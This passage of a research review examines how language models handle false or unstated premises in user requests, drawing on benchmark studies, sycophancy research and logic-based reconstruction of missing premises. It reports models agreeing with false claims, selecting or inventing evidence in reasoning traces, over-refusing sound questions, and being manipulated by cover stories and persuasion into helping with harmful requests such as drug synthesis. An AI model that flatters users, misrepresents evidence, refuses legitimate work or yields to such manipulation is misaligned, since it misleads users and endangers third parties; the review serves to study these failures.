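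Replies often corrected a false assumption and still went along with the patient. GPT-5 corrected at least one false assumption in 88% of its replies and went along with the patient in 73%, so at least 61 of the 100 replies did both. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 78% and 60%, an overlap of at least 38 replies. Even when given a list of the patient's false assumptions, GPT-5 went along in 60% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 33%. The list removed any difficulty in finding the assumptions, so the remaining failures were in responding to them.

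The physicians on the project counted any instructions for removing the splinter as a failure, even alongside advice to seek emergency care. In 3 of 10 GPT-5 replies that they examined closely, the correction took up no more than 5% of the text. A warning followed by instructions may still be better than a warning alone, since a patient may go ahead regardless. The study didn't follow what patients do after reading such replies, which would help to settle this.

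Sambara and colleagues also tried a simple form of reconstruction, in which the model had to identify any false or unsupported assumptions before answering. The models didn't correct more assumptions overall, but all five accepted them less often. The drop was 24 points for Qwen 3 32B and only one point for GPT-5. If this holds elsewhere, writing out the premises may change how models respond to assumptions they already detect as doubtful more than it helps them detect new ones.

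Reasoning traces, the text that some models produce before they answer, also show models supporting false claims despite expressing doubt. Sathyanathan and colleagues read the traces behind 240 answers in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. The model expressed uncertainty in 57% of the traces. In those cases, it usually went on to make small errors while gathering support for the claim, then built on them until it reached a confident conclusion.

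In 43% of cases the model selected favourable facts, omitted contrary ones or misrepresented the evidence. In about 12% it invented evidence, nearly always when the user wanted a piece of writing. The researchers describe the selective use of evidence as deceptive. A less dramatic reading is that a model asked for supporting evidence looks only for that and treats reasons for doubt as an obstacle to the task. On either reading, the answers didn't show the user all the reasons the models had to object.

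### False alarms on sound questions

A model could catch every false assumption by objecting to every question, so its detection rate means little without also knowing how often it objects to questions that contain no false assumptions.

*PremiseSQL* includes the original, sound questions as well as the flawed versions. Under the ordinary instruction, models wrote a query for 99% of the sound questions, so they rarely raised false alarms, but they also missed most of the flaws. Lin and colleagues then tried a mild warning, which said that the question might contain errors and asked the model to check first, and a strong warning, which said that the question did contain a flaw, even though this was false for all the sound questions.

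| Average over 16 models | Flaws pointed out | Sound questions accepted as valid | Sound questions given a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction | 32% | not asked | 99% |
| Mild warning | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| Strong warning | 93% | 32% | 52% |

The strong warning's 93% detection rate therefore greatly overstates how well models can spot flaws. When told that something was wrong, models agreed, and they also rejected about two-thirds of the sound questions. The mild warning doubled detection while causing models to reject far fewer sound questions. Results under the mild warning varied a lot between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 71% of the flaws and still accepted 99% of the sound questions, whereas DeepSeek V3.2 caught 90% but accepted only 44%. Gemini's result suggests that models can check for flaws without raising many false alarms.

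Zhu and colleagues ran a similar control with 150 sound questions about cancer. The cautious prompt that raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's correction rate to 88% also lowered the share of sound questions the model handled properly from 96% to 68%. (The paper's abstract gives 80% for corrections and 41% for false alarms, and the 41% matches the results for GPT-4o.) Scores on five standard medical tests also fell. When they instead added a monitoring agent to a team of simulated doctors, the team found a false presupposition in 65% of the questions that had none.

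Whether the cautious prompt is worth using depends on how common false assumptions are. In the forum that Sambara and colleagues searched, their method flagged 1,103 of 33,090 usable questions as having one, or about 33 in every 1,000. If Gemini 2.5 Pro performed as it did on *Cancer-Myth*, the cautious prompt would lead it to correct about 15 more of those 33 and wrongly challenge about 270 more of the other 967.

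That comparison almost certainly makes the prompt look worse than it is, because the sound questions in *Cancer-Myth* were ones that models had already mistaken for flawed. A missed error about cancer treatment can also do much more harm than an unnecessary correction. But when false assumptions are this rare, even a modest rate of false alarms would produce more wrong challenges than right ones. *PremiseSQL* avoids this problem by making exactly half of its questions flawed, a far higher proportion than in the questions most assistants receive.

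The 3% figure may also be too low for some users. *What Patients Really Ask* (Xiong, Jia, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found incorrect assumptions in a considerable portion of the patients' questions it collected. These questions were more likely to follow earlier questions that also contained incorrect assumptions. If so, a model could reasonably check more carefully after the first false assumption in a conversation, without treating every new user as confused.

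Poor checking of a question's assumptions can make answers worse even when the user never sees an objection. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak verification of presuppositions lowers performance on general question answering.

### Accommodation or sycophancy

The habit in step 2 resembles accommodation, in which a model leaves a premise unchallenged because the question is about something else. But language models also show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of the truth. This could produce many of the same failures, since a sycophantic model may accept a premise because the user seems to want it to be true.

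Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky argue for accommodation in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (2026). They examined three factors that affect whether people accommodate an assumption: whether it is the speaker's main point, how the speaker words it, and how reliable its source seems. The same factors affected language models and helped explain why their performance varied across *Cancer-Myth*, a benchmark on safety facts and another on sycophancy in personal matters. Adding "wait a minute", a phrase people use to object to a presupposition, made models challenge harmful beliefs more often while false positives stayed low.

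The database questions also favour accommodation over sycophancy as an explanation. Someone who asks for the "person with id 5" has no opinion to defend, and a model gets no approval by assuming they mean an actor. Yet unsupported assumptions were by far the most common failure on these questions. The *MedRedFlag* results are also hard to explain by flattery alone, because GPT-5 told most of the patients they were wrong before it helped them. Sambara and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to equate being helpful with answering the question as asked, which is not quite accommodation or sycophancy.

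Other results fit sycophancy better. In the experiment on German parties, GPT-4o answered 90% of the direct questions correctly when the right answer was "yes", but only 64% when it was "no". Those questions didn't presuppose the false position, so the model had nothing to accommodate. Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to the way people avoid contradicting each other to save face. Sathyanathan and colleagues likewise suspect that models treat agreement as what the user wants. Their strongest wordings, which make the user's wishes unmistakable, produced the most agreement. The physicians who reviewed replies for *MedRedFlag* found that models also struggled when patients were very anxious or rejecting a diagnosis.

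Accommodation and sycophancy are probably both at work, and the mixture is likely to depend on how much the user seems to care about the answer. The proposal's success depends on which one dominates. A model that merely accommodates should do well when it checks a premise directly, because the premise is then the topic instead of the background. GPT-4o often answered a direct question about a premise correctly but then accepted the same falsehood in a loaded question. A sycophantic model might answer in the user's favour even when it checks the premise directly, so its written list of premises would only appear to test them.

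## Whether charitable reading makes models exploitable

Most of the users in the last section would have welcomed a correction. Step 3 of the argument, that a user can gain by leaving a premise unsaid, is about people who wouldn't welcome one. Testing this step requires a definition of what such a user exploits.

A model is exploitable through a hidden premise if it helps when the user leaves the premise unsaid and would not help if it knew that the premise was false. In the savings request, one hidden premise is that the account belongs to the mother. Suppose the assistant makes the transfer when the message doesn't mention the owner, but would refuse if it knew that the account was a thief's. It is then exploitable through that premise. Because models often respond differently to the same message from one run to the next, exploitability is a matter of degree:

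$$E = P(\text{help} \mid \text{premise unsaid}) - P(\text{help} \mid \text{model knows the premise is false})$$

If an assistant moves the money in 60% of runs in the first case and 5% in the second, its $E$ is 55 percentage points.

The definition describes the model and leaves out the user's honesty. If the son mistyped the account number, the assistant makes the same transfer and the mother loses the same money, but this is honest error rather than exploitation. A deceiver can look for premises with a high $E$ and build his requests around them, whereas honest mistakes are spread over all sorts of premises, including many that the model would catch.

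Openly harmful requests are a separate issue. If the man writes that he wants the money out before his mother notices, and the assistant moves it anyway, the problem is what the assistant is willing to do. This assistant has a low $E$ because it helps in both cases, so a low $E$ alone doesn't make a model safe.

A deceiver can also lie, for example by writing that the account is his mother's. Many experiments on this subject test false claims like this one rather than premises the user leaves unstated. These experiments also mostly concern the user's purpose, the kind of premise for which a model has the least evidence.

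### Silence, candour and cover stories

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) matches the definition most closely. It tests 20 models on 115 tasks, each with a harmless version, a malicious version and an ambiguous version whose wording fits either purpose. The researchers worded the ambiguous version five ways and had another model grade the answers. On average, the models answered all five wordings safely for 53% of the tasks, answered all five unsafely for 21%, and gave a mixture of safe and unsafe answers for the rest. A malicious user who didn't state their purpose could therefore get an unsafe answer to nearly half the tasks by trying all five wordings. These figures are rough, because the grader's harm scores for ambiguous requests differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

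That is evidence about the first term of $E$. For the second, *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) tested one model, Qwen3-32B, on requests from the same collection. The model could help fully, help within limits, ask a question or refuse. It scored 0.87 on the paper's scale of assistance for harmless requests and 0.03 for malicious ones, so this model, at least, almost never chose to help when the malice was plain.

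In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute asked 14 models for the same information under two framings, one admitting a criminal purpose and the other giving an innocent cover story. They graded the answers on two six-point scales. "Actionability" measures how ready the answer is to use, and "information access" measures how far it goes beyond what a web search would easily find. A refusal scores 1 on both.

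The innocent framing raised actionability by an average of 0.86 points (between 0.41 and 1.24, depending on the model) and information access by 1.20 points (between 0.70 and 1.34). Claude Sonnet 4 went from 1.25 to 2.03 on actionability, where 2 means generic information. Under the innocent framing, predicted scores ranged from 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.26 for a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. The cover story worked on every model, but the material it produced was mostly of little practical use. Across both framings, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2 on actionability. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones might give more useful answers to someone who successfully lies about their purpose.

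Both framings in that evaluation state the purpose. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) compared giving no reason with giving a good one, using 398 questions that sound harmful but that a user could ask for a harmless reason. The 14 models supplied between 11% and 38% of the harmless information the user needed when he gave no reason, and between 25% and 72% when he gave the reason in the same message, although nothing in the message proved that it was true.

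This result goes against step 3 as it stands. A deceiver does better by keeping quiet than by admitting a bad purpose, but if his request sounds suspicious, he may do better still by inventing a good purpose. Silence is probably most useful for requests that sound ordinary, such as the one about the mother's savings, where an explanation might only draw attention to who owns the account.

Users can also influence a model without telling it anything about their purpose. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) held 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning switched on. The researchers asked for help making regulated drugs, with or without one of seven well-known persuasion techniques. The models complied 35.3% of the time without a technique and 51.3% with one. Flattery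 added about 7 percentage points, an appeal to authority about 10, appeals to shared identity 22, and appeals to consistency with an earlier agreement 36. The researchers warn against ranking the techniques by these figures, because the effects depended heavily on how each appeal was worded.

Claiming expertise doesn't always make a model less cautious. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that five models did not reliably give fewer caveats to users who said they were physicians or researchers. The odds of a caveat were about twice as high for users who claimed to be physicians, though the margin of error included no effect.

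There is only weak evidence that a deadline, like the one in the savings request, makes models easier to exploit. In *Same Intent, Different Actions*, Kim (2026) gave three small Qwen3 models tools and openly harmful requests in Korean. Each model had the most violations when the wording was urgent (6%, 10% and 15% of runs, compared with 0%, 2% and 5% for neutral wording), but the effect of urgency was not statistically significant in follow-up tests.

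Some newer models are vulnerable too. *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (Chen, Zi and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can use the unstated context of a conversation to draw socially harmful content from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, among others.

### Whether models weigh a speaker's motives

A model that can't tell when a speaker has a reason to mislead it would be easy to exploit however cautious its developers wanted it to be. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested this ability by comparing models with an ideal listener from cognitive science. The ideal listener assumes that a speaker decides what to recommend by weighing two rewards:

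$$R_{\text{joint}} = \lambda R_L + (1 - \lambda) R_S$$

Here $R_L$ is what the listener gains by following the recommendation, $R_S$ is what the speaker gains, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The listener then infers the product's likely quality from the recommendation. Praise from a close friend who earns nothing by it is good evidence, but a stranger on a large commission would probably have praised a bad product too, so his praise is poor evidence.

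In short written scenarios, models judged recommendations from 16 speakers who differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they stood to earn. The judgments of GPT-4o and three other leading models of the time had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 with the ideal listener's judgments and above 0.9 with people's. Three reasoning models matched the ideal listener less closely, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.72.

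The researchers then gave three of the models transcripts of 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, and the correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a reminder to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to between 0.03 and 0.31. The models generally did better on short transcripts than on long ones.

These models could evidently reason about motives but often failed to do so when the motives were buried among other details. This resembles the cancer questions in the last section, where a cautious prompt made a model use knowledge it already had. The evidence has limits, though. A low correlation means that a model's opinion of the product didn't fit its own estimates of the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives, so a model could score badly by being too suspicious as well as by being gullible. The speakers were also advertisers, and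 a model may treat the user who gives it instructions differently. The models in the YouTube experiment are also about two years old.

### Charity as the cause

Users who deceive a model can gain by it, but that doesn't show that charity is the reason. The relevant charity is about motive, meaning the model assumes that the user has a decent purpose. If this charity is the cause, we would expect the model to form a favourable view of the user's purpose and to help because of that view.

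There is reasonable evidence that models form such views. When Kumar and his colleagues asked the ordinary version of Qwen3-32B about the ambiguous requests, it identified bad intent in at most 23% of them. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes safety classifiers, models that label requests as safe or harmful, that were trained to also state the user's intent. When the classifiers wrongly passed a disguised harmful request, their statement of the intent tended to repeat the cover story.

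It is much less clear that models help *because* they think well of the user. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes reasoning models that recognise a request as harmful and then justify helping, for instance by assuming that the user is a researcher. This charitable reading looks more like an excuse for helping than the reason for it.

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,018 reasoning traces from four open models that had gone along with harmful requests. Only 1.4% of the sentences gave the user an innocent motive as a reason to help. In 70% of the traces that reached harmful content, the five sentences before it contained no caution or justification of any kind. This seems to be evidence against charitable reading as the cause, but only weak evidence, because a model that took the user's good purpose for granted would have no need to write it down.

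Charity less easily explains the effects of wording. In a quarter of Uppaal and colleagues' tasks, rewording the ambiguous request changed the answer from safe to unsafe or the reverse, even though every wording left the purpose equally unclear. A model that helped because it assumed a decent purpose should have made the same assumption each time. Flattery, similarly, is not evidence of what the user wants the drug for. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learned from human writing that people tend to comply after such cues, and that human feedback then rewarded agreeable answers. Charity could still explain part of the effect of authority, since a model may suppose that an expert has a good reason to ask.

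Kumar and colleagues came closest to testing directly whether charity makes models exploitable. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that described the same uses of AI but gave the users different motives. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users inferred bad intent in 78% of harmless requests and 99% of ambiguous ones. It helped slightly less than the original model with harmless requests (0.79 against 0.87) but far more with malicious ones (0.27 against 0.03). The increase in help with malicious requests is the opposite of what we would expect if charity were the cause.

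The training had also made the model more antisocial, according to tests of personality and alignment, so the experiment can't show what suspicion alone would do to a well-behaved model. It does show that a model can assume a user has bad intent and still help him. The suspicious copy also didn't adjust its trust to the evidence. A user's history made no difference to how it read an ambiguous request, whereas the other copies were 26 to 29 points more likely to see bad intent when the same user's earlier requests had been exploitative rather than decent.

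Charitable reading is therefore probably one of several causes of exploitability. It is the most natural explanation when a model complies with an ordinary-sounding request without comment. But models also respond to pressure and to small changes in wording, and would still do so if they stopped assuming that users mean well.

### Objections

Some of what looks like misplaced trust may be missing knowledge. A model that hasn't learned that certain details would help a forger has no basis for questioning a request for them, and making it warier of users won't supply that knowledge. Uppaal and colleagues separated the two problems by showing each model the ambiguous requests it had answered unsafely, without its earlier answers, and asking whether each request called for full help, limited help or a refusal. Choosing full help meant the model had failed to recognise the risk, while choosing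 limited help or refusal meant it could recognise the risk but hadn't acted on it. Both failures were common, though their proportions varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 was among the models that more often recognised the risk.

The objection is thus right about some failures and wrong about others. It also conflates failing to detect that a premise is false with failing to notice that an important premise is unverified. An exploitable model always fails in the first way, since by definition it wouldn't help if it detected the falsehood. Nobody expects an assistant to identify the owner of an account it has never seen. Vigilance would mean noticing that the ownership is unverified and that it matters, which takes no special knowledge of the account.

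Another objection accepts that models are exploitable and denies that this is a fault. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the people who send a certain request are dishonest. Helping an honest sender does him an amount of good $b$, and helping a dishonest one does an amount of harm $h$ that he couldn't have done otherwise. Helping everyone is then better than refusing everyone if

$$(1 - q)\,b > q\,h$$

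Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask which medicines are dangerous to combine wants to hurt somebody. Answering is right unless the harm from helping that person is more than 9,999 times the benefit to an honest one. The harm may well be small, because that person could find the same warning on the packet. In the fraud evaluation, Mai and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the answers offered nothing beyond what a basic web search would provide. Suspicion can also leave honest users without help. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, when users didn't explain themselves, even the most forthcoming model withheld more than 60% of the harmless information they needed.

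This objection is sound but incomplete. It limits what step 3 can establish, because a user can gain by leaving a premise unsaid even when the model behaved as it should have. Whether the model should behave differently depends on the request. If waiting a day to move the savings would cost the mother $20 in interest, and a thief would take $40,000, then making every such transfer is better than refusing them all only if fewer than about one sender in 2,000 is dishonest. The share of dishonest senders will also rise once thieves learn that an assistant makes these transfers. This comparison leaves out a third option, which is for the assistant to phone the mother first.

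A last objection is that refusing to be charitable achieves little, because a deceiver can state the false premise himself. If the assistant asks who owns the account, the thief will say that his mother does. Considerable evidence supports this objection. Every model in the fraud evaluation gave more help when the request came with an innocent cover story, and every model that Zheng and colleagues tested gave more when the user stated a purpose. They also found that conversations reached similar levels of harm however cautious the model's first reply had been. But the information they counted was harmless by design, and stating a purpose in the first message raised a model's average harm score by at most 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Their results are therefore better evidence of what an honest user gains by explaining himself than of what a liar gains.

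Getting a deceptive user to state a premise can still help, because the model can then check it against other evidence. This helped in the folder tasks described earlier but backfired in the reservation tasks, so having contrary evidence is not enough if the model doesn't use it. Models can seldom check claims about purpose this way, so asking users to state their premises is most useful for claims about facts and authority. For example, if a thief says that an account is his mother's, the assistant can ask the bank whose name is on it.

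## Recovering the missing premises of a request

An assistant will ask the bank who is named on an account only if it has realised that the name matters. According to step 4 of the argument, reconstruction can reveal such a premise. But there are many ways to complete the same request, and most of them don't help an assistant decide what to check.

### Closing the gap

Call the stated premises of an argument $P$ and its conclusion $c$. The argument is incomplete if $P$ could be true and $c$ false, which logicians write as

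$$P \nvdash c$$

Reconstruction looks for a set of additions, $\Delta$, that rules this out:

$$P \cup \Delta \vdash c$$

In the savings request, $P$ contains only the claim that the man looks after his mother's finances, and $c$ is that the assistant should move her savings to the account below. There is a gap between them, because he could look after her finances even if the account belonged to a stranger.

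Unfortunately, a premise of the form "if $P$, then $c$" will close the gap in any argument. Here it would be "If he looks after his mother's finances, the assistant should move her savings to the account below." If the man had written only that it was Tuesday, "If it is Tuesday, the assistant should move her savings" would have completed his argument equally well.

Pastor and Oostdijk faced this problem when they built a collection of 1,482 tweets about vaccines and immigration, in which annotators marked missing premises and conclusions. They call entailment "nearly vacuous" as a test on its own. They keep it as a check that no step is missing, and they use argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning, to limit what annotators may add. They also reject conditionals that merely restate the step from premise to conclusion.

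One of the tweets argues that a vaccine's protection was unproven because Deborah Birx, a former White House health official, said so. The argument follows a scheme in which a statement is probably true if the person making it is in a position to know about the subject. An annotator who recognises this scheme can supply the missing premise, that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines. This premise is more specific than "if she said it, it is true", so a reader knows what to check.

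A scheme can help with the savings request too. In the scheme for reasoning from a goal to a means, one premise is the goal and another is that the action would achieve it. The man gives neither, so an assistant using this scheme would ask what the transfer is for. With a scheme about who is entitled to give instructions, it would ask about his authority instead. Pastor and Oostdijk found that even trained annotators applied schemes in "individual but stable ways", so choosing the scheme is already part of interpreting the request.

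### Three ways to complete the savings request

Each of these additions is enough to close the gap:

| Addition | Wording | What it makes worth checking |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial conditional | If he looks after her finances, the assistant should move her savings to the account below. | Whether he looks after her finances |
| Sweeping premise | The assistant should make any transfer that a person who looks after the owner's finances asks for. | Whether the bank really gives such people that much freedom |
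| Narrow premise | He holds a power of attorney covering this account, and the assistant should make any transfer that the holder of one asks for. | Whether the document exists and covers her savings |

An assistant that stopped at the trivial conditional would check only what the man had already told it. With the sweeping premise, it would look up the bank's rules and probably refuse, because many people who pay a parent's bills have no right to move the parent's savings. With the narrow premise, it would ask for a document, which is more useful than either of the other responses.

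Argumentation theorists use several criteria to choose between such additions. One is plausibility, which counts against the sweeping premise. Another is relevance, which excludes additions unrelated to the rest of the argument. Pastor and Oostdijk enforce a simple version of it by requiring at least two premises to share a term. A third is commitment, meaning what the speaker would have to accept given what he has said. The man has committed himself to having some role in his mother's finances, but not to holding a legal document he never mentioned.

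Adding only premises the speaker is committed to avoids distorting his argument. Attributing the sweeping premise to the man would create a straw man, a version of his argument that is easier to attack than the one he made, while attributing the power of attorney to him would give him a better case than he has offered.

None of the three added premises covers who owns the receiving account. The narrow one looks the most careful, and an assistant that verified the power of attorney would have a complete argument with true factual premises. But it could still send the savings to a thief if the man is an honest son being deceived by a fraudster on the phone. The weak point is the rule that the assistant should make any transfer the holder of a power of attorney asks for, because its exceptions include the most dangerous possibilities.

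### Rules with exceptions

David and Hunter (2025), in *A Logic-based Framework for Decoding Enthymemes in Argument Maps*, deal with exceptions by treating missing premises as default rules. A default rule has the form

$$\frac{\alpha : \beta}{\gamma}$$

and means that if $\alpha$ is established and nothing shows that $\beta$ is false, one may conclude $\gamma$. For the savings request, $\alpha$ could be that the holder of a power of attorney asks for a transfer, $\beta$ that the transfer serves the owner, and $\gamma$ that the assistant should make it.

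This rule is better because it includes the condition that the ordinary rule left out. An objector can now accept that the document is genuine and still attack the argument by showing that the transfer doesn't serve her. But the rule applies whenever the assistant can't show that $\beta$ is false, so the less the assistant knows about the receiving account, the more easily it reaches the conclusion. The same habit makes models exploitable. Moving $\beta$ to the left of the colon removes this weakness by requiring the assistant to establish $\beta$, but it also blocks every honest transfer whose purpose nobody can prove.

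David and Hunter choose between possible reconstructions by looking at the surrounding debate. They start from a map that shows which arguments support or attack which others, and search for the missing rules that make the logical arguments agree with as many of those links as possible. A single request has no such map, but an assistant could make a small one by listing some likely objections, such as "that isn't her account", and asking which missing premise each would attack.

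### Assumptions used and assumptions needed

The philosopher Robert Ennis distinguished between used and needed assumptions. A used assumption is one the speaker relied on in his thinking, so whether an assumption was used is a fact about him. A needed assumption is one without which the argument would not be good, whether or not he thought of it.

The honest son may have used the assumption that his mother wants the money moved, because she said something like it last week. A thief writing the same message uses no assumption about her wishes. He probably assumes only that the assistant won't check. Reconstructing used assumptions would require working out what someone is thinking when he might be hiding it, whereas the needed assumptions are the same for both men. Used assumptions matter more when a model is correcting an honest mistake, because the correction depends on what the person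 believes.

"Needed" is harder to define than it sounds. The power of attorney isn't strictly needed, because the mother might own the account jointly with her son or might have approved the transfer herself. One way to make the idea precise is to say that a premise $q$ is needed if it follows from every acceptable way of completing the argument:

$$P \cup \Delta \vdash q \quad \text{for every acceptable } \Delta$$

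On this definition, the savings request depends on the premise that the mother, or somebody entitled to act for her, has authorised the transfer. This premise is weaker than the narrow one and more useful to an assistant, because several kinds of evidence could establish it. An assistant that insisted on a power of attorney would turn away a son with a joint account for no good reason.

Which premises are needed now depends on what counts as an "acceptable" addition. If the trivial conditional counts, almost nothing is needed, because it completes the argument without mentioning authority. If an acceptable completion only has to establish authority, the ownership of the receiving account still isn't needed. It becomes needed once the standard is that a transfer must be authorised and must also serve the owner. That standard has to come from the bank's rules, the law, or whoever decides what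 the assistant is for, because logic can't provide it.

### Judging rival reconstructions

If several reconstructions are acceptable, an assistant needs some way to compare them. Ben-Naim, David and Hunter, in *An Axiomatic Study of a Modular Evaluation of Enthymeme Decoding*, propose six criteria, each with its own score between 0 and 1:

- The conclusion follows from the premises.
- The confidence that the premises justify matches the confidence of the conclusion.
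- The premises are consistent with one another.
- No premise is idle.
- The reconstruction stays close to the original.
- It has the right amount of detail for its purpose.

In their framework, a reconstruction can also remove information. In their example, someone argues that Bob is often happy because he is wealthy, is a researcher, makes people happy and seems to be loved. One reconstruction keeps only his profession and adds the premise that researchers are often happy. Another keeps the love he gives and receives, and adds that this usually makes people happy. Both are tidier than the original, but a sceptic would need to check different claims in each.

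Removing unneeded premises helps with the savings request. Once the assistant adds the premise that the man has power of attorney, it no longer needs the only support he gave, which was that he looks after his mother's finances from day to day. A user's most prominent claim may not be the one that would justify the request. But the assistant would probably also remove the five o'clock deadline, since it gives no reason to send the money to this account. Deadlines are common in scams, so an assistant that discarded the original wording would lose a warning sign.

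Matching confidence is also useful. In the simple logic that Ben-Naim and colleagues use for their examples, a conclusion gets the confidence of its weakest premise. If an assistant is 95% sure that the power of attorney is genuine but only 60% sure that the receiving account is the mother's, it should be 60% confident in the conclusion, and checking the document further won't raise that. This requires someone to have already listed the ownership of the account as a premise. The framework only scores candidate reconstructions, so other methods have to produce them.

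### Generating a premise and proving that it works

Feng and Hunter built a system that does produce them. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, they start with a stated premise and a claim, for example that Jane teaches piano and that she spent the morning reading with a cup of coffee. The system then works as follows:

1. A language model, DeepSeek v3.2, writes one, two or three short statements that lead from the premise to the claim. A good one for Jane would be that none of her students had a lesson that day.
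2. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom.
3. A program translates the graphs into logical formulas. "The boy does not want to go" becomes $\text{arg0}(\text{want}, \text{boy}) \land \neg(\text{arg1}(\text{want}, \text{go}) \land \text{arg0}(\text{go}, \text{boy}))$, where arg0 marks who does something and arg1 marks what it is done to.
4. Another model compares the parts of the claim with the parts of the premises and treats close matches as identical. "A tiger is moving" and "a tiger is walking" have a similarity of 0.85, well above the threshold. A further model marks pairs that contradict each other, such as a tiger walking and the same tiger sleeping.
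5. An automated solver checks whether the premises are inconsistent with the denial of the claim. If they are, the claim follows.

Feng and Hunter tested the system on two datasets, one of short stories like Jane's and one of arguments from debates. These are the shares of 250 items in each for which it found that the claim followed, when "follows" was always the right answer:

| Added to the stated premise | Stories | Debates |
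|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The dataset's own missing premise | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One step written by the model | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two steps | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three steps | 71.6% | 56.0% |

A system that always answered "follows" would score 100% on this measure. But scores also rose on a mixed set, where half of the added premises were meant not to support the claim, so the improvement doesn't come only from answering "follows" more often.

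Adding the datasets' own premises hardly helped (second row of the table), even though they are the official right answers. The system must therefore be missing many sound inferences in its translation or matching. The model's own steps probably help more partly because they are short and stay close to the claim's wording, which makes the parts easier to match.

The approximations would be risky in a bank. The graphs leave out verb tenses, so "she agreed to the transfer" and "she will agree to the transfer" have the same graph. In some tests, the matching step accepts similarities as low as 0.55, which could easily let "his account" match "her account".

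A deeper limitation is that the model is given the claim in advance and writes steps that lead to it. When prompted, it also writes "unhelpful" steps from the same stated premise to an unrelated or opposite conclusion. That it can connect a premise to a conclusion is therefore not evidence that the connection is true or that anyone relied on it. The added steps restate the trivial conditional in more natural language, so a successful proof shows only that the savings request would be reasonable *if* those steps were true.

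A later paper, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), applied nearly the same method to 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts. The system had to say whether one statement supported the other, attacked it or did neither. It was right in 42.6% of cases with no added premises, 51.2% with one and 55.5% with four. Guessing would be right in about 33%. But the researchers told the language model the correct relation before it wrote its premises, and they added no premises to the unrelated pairs. The results are therefore better evidence about proving a known relation than about discovering one.

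Longer chains helped the proofs but would make checking harder. The model connected "landfills produce a lot of odor" to "landfills are bad for handling our trash" with only one added premise, that odor is a negative environmental impact. Its longer version went through poor decomposition, harmful gases, polluted air and damage to human health. Each is a new claim that might be false, and a person could object to the smell of a landfill without believing any of them.

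In 2025, Ku and colleagues tried debate instead of formal proof. Two language models argued about which of two candidate premises an argument relied on, and could change their answers. They chose correctly more often than a single model did, and the gain came from responding to each other rather than from having more attempts. Accuracy fell when the researchers assigned each model a side to defend. Debate may therefore be a good way to choose between candidates, but the models in this experiment didn't have to generate the candidates.

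### How far people agree on what is missing

The tests above assume that each argument has a right answer. The tweets in Pastor and Oostdijk's study suggest that people often disagree about what that answer is. In one typical tweet, someone refuses a COVID vaccine "because one day I want to have babies", leaving readers to supply the premise that vaccines cause infertility. At least three trained annotators read each tweet and decided whether it had a missing premise, a missing conclusion or neither.

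Pastor and Oostdijk measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.516 for whether anything was missing and 0.453 for the full three-way choice. For the three-way choice, it ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches. All batches used the same guidelines, and the variation depended mostly on which annotators had worked on the batch.

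These figures probably overstate how well people would agree about a request. They measure agreement only on whether a part is missing and which part, so two annotators could count as agreeing even if they wrote different premises. The guidelines also allowed only one missing part per tweet, apart from obvious background knowledge, while the savings request has at least five hidden premises.

Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. The annotators found the work exhausting and reported that their quality dropped after about two hours. But in other cases each reading was defensible. One angry tweet was about false data behind a recommendation to vaccinate children. One annotator thought the missing premise was that using false data is an outrage. Another thought it was a larger claim, that the authorities were manipulating data to gain control over people. A third found no missing premise.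 A fact-checker who started from the first reading would have little to investigate beyond the data, while one who started from the second would look into the authorities' motives.

Annotators agreed more when they had less freedom. During training, three volunteers had an alpha of only 0.018 on the first set of tweets. It rose to 0.454 by the third set, after the researchers asked them to write each premise in its own slot and defined more exactly which topics counted, but fell on the fourth. This suggests that a model will answer more consistently if asked about particular kinds of premise, such as who owns the receiving account and who authorised the transfer, than if asked only what is missing.

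In October 2026, Pastor and Oostdijk reexamined the same tweets in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, this time with five votes on each. The votes split on 37% of the tweets. Independent readers would probably have split more often, because for most tweets two of the five votes came from validators who had seen the earlier annotations.

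The researchers also trained models to detect whether a tweet had a missing part. The scores stayed at around 0.67, where 1 is perfect, however the models were trained. These were small classifiers, so the ceiling may not apply to current language models. They relied on visible signs of argument, such as a judgment with an explicit reason attached. For 81% of the tweets in which at least four votes found a missing part, no model put the probability of a missing part above 65%. Many of these tweets placed one statement after another without stating the connection.

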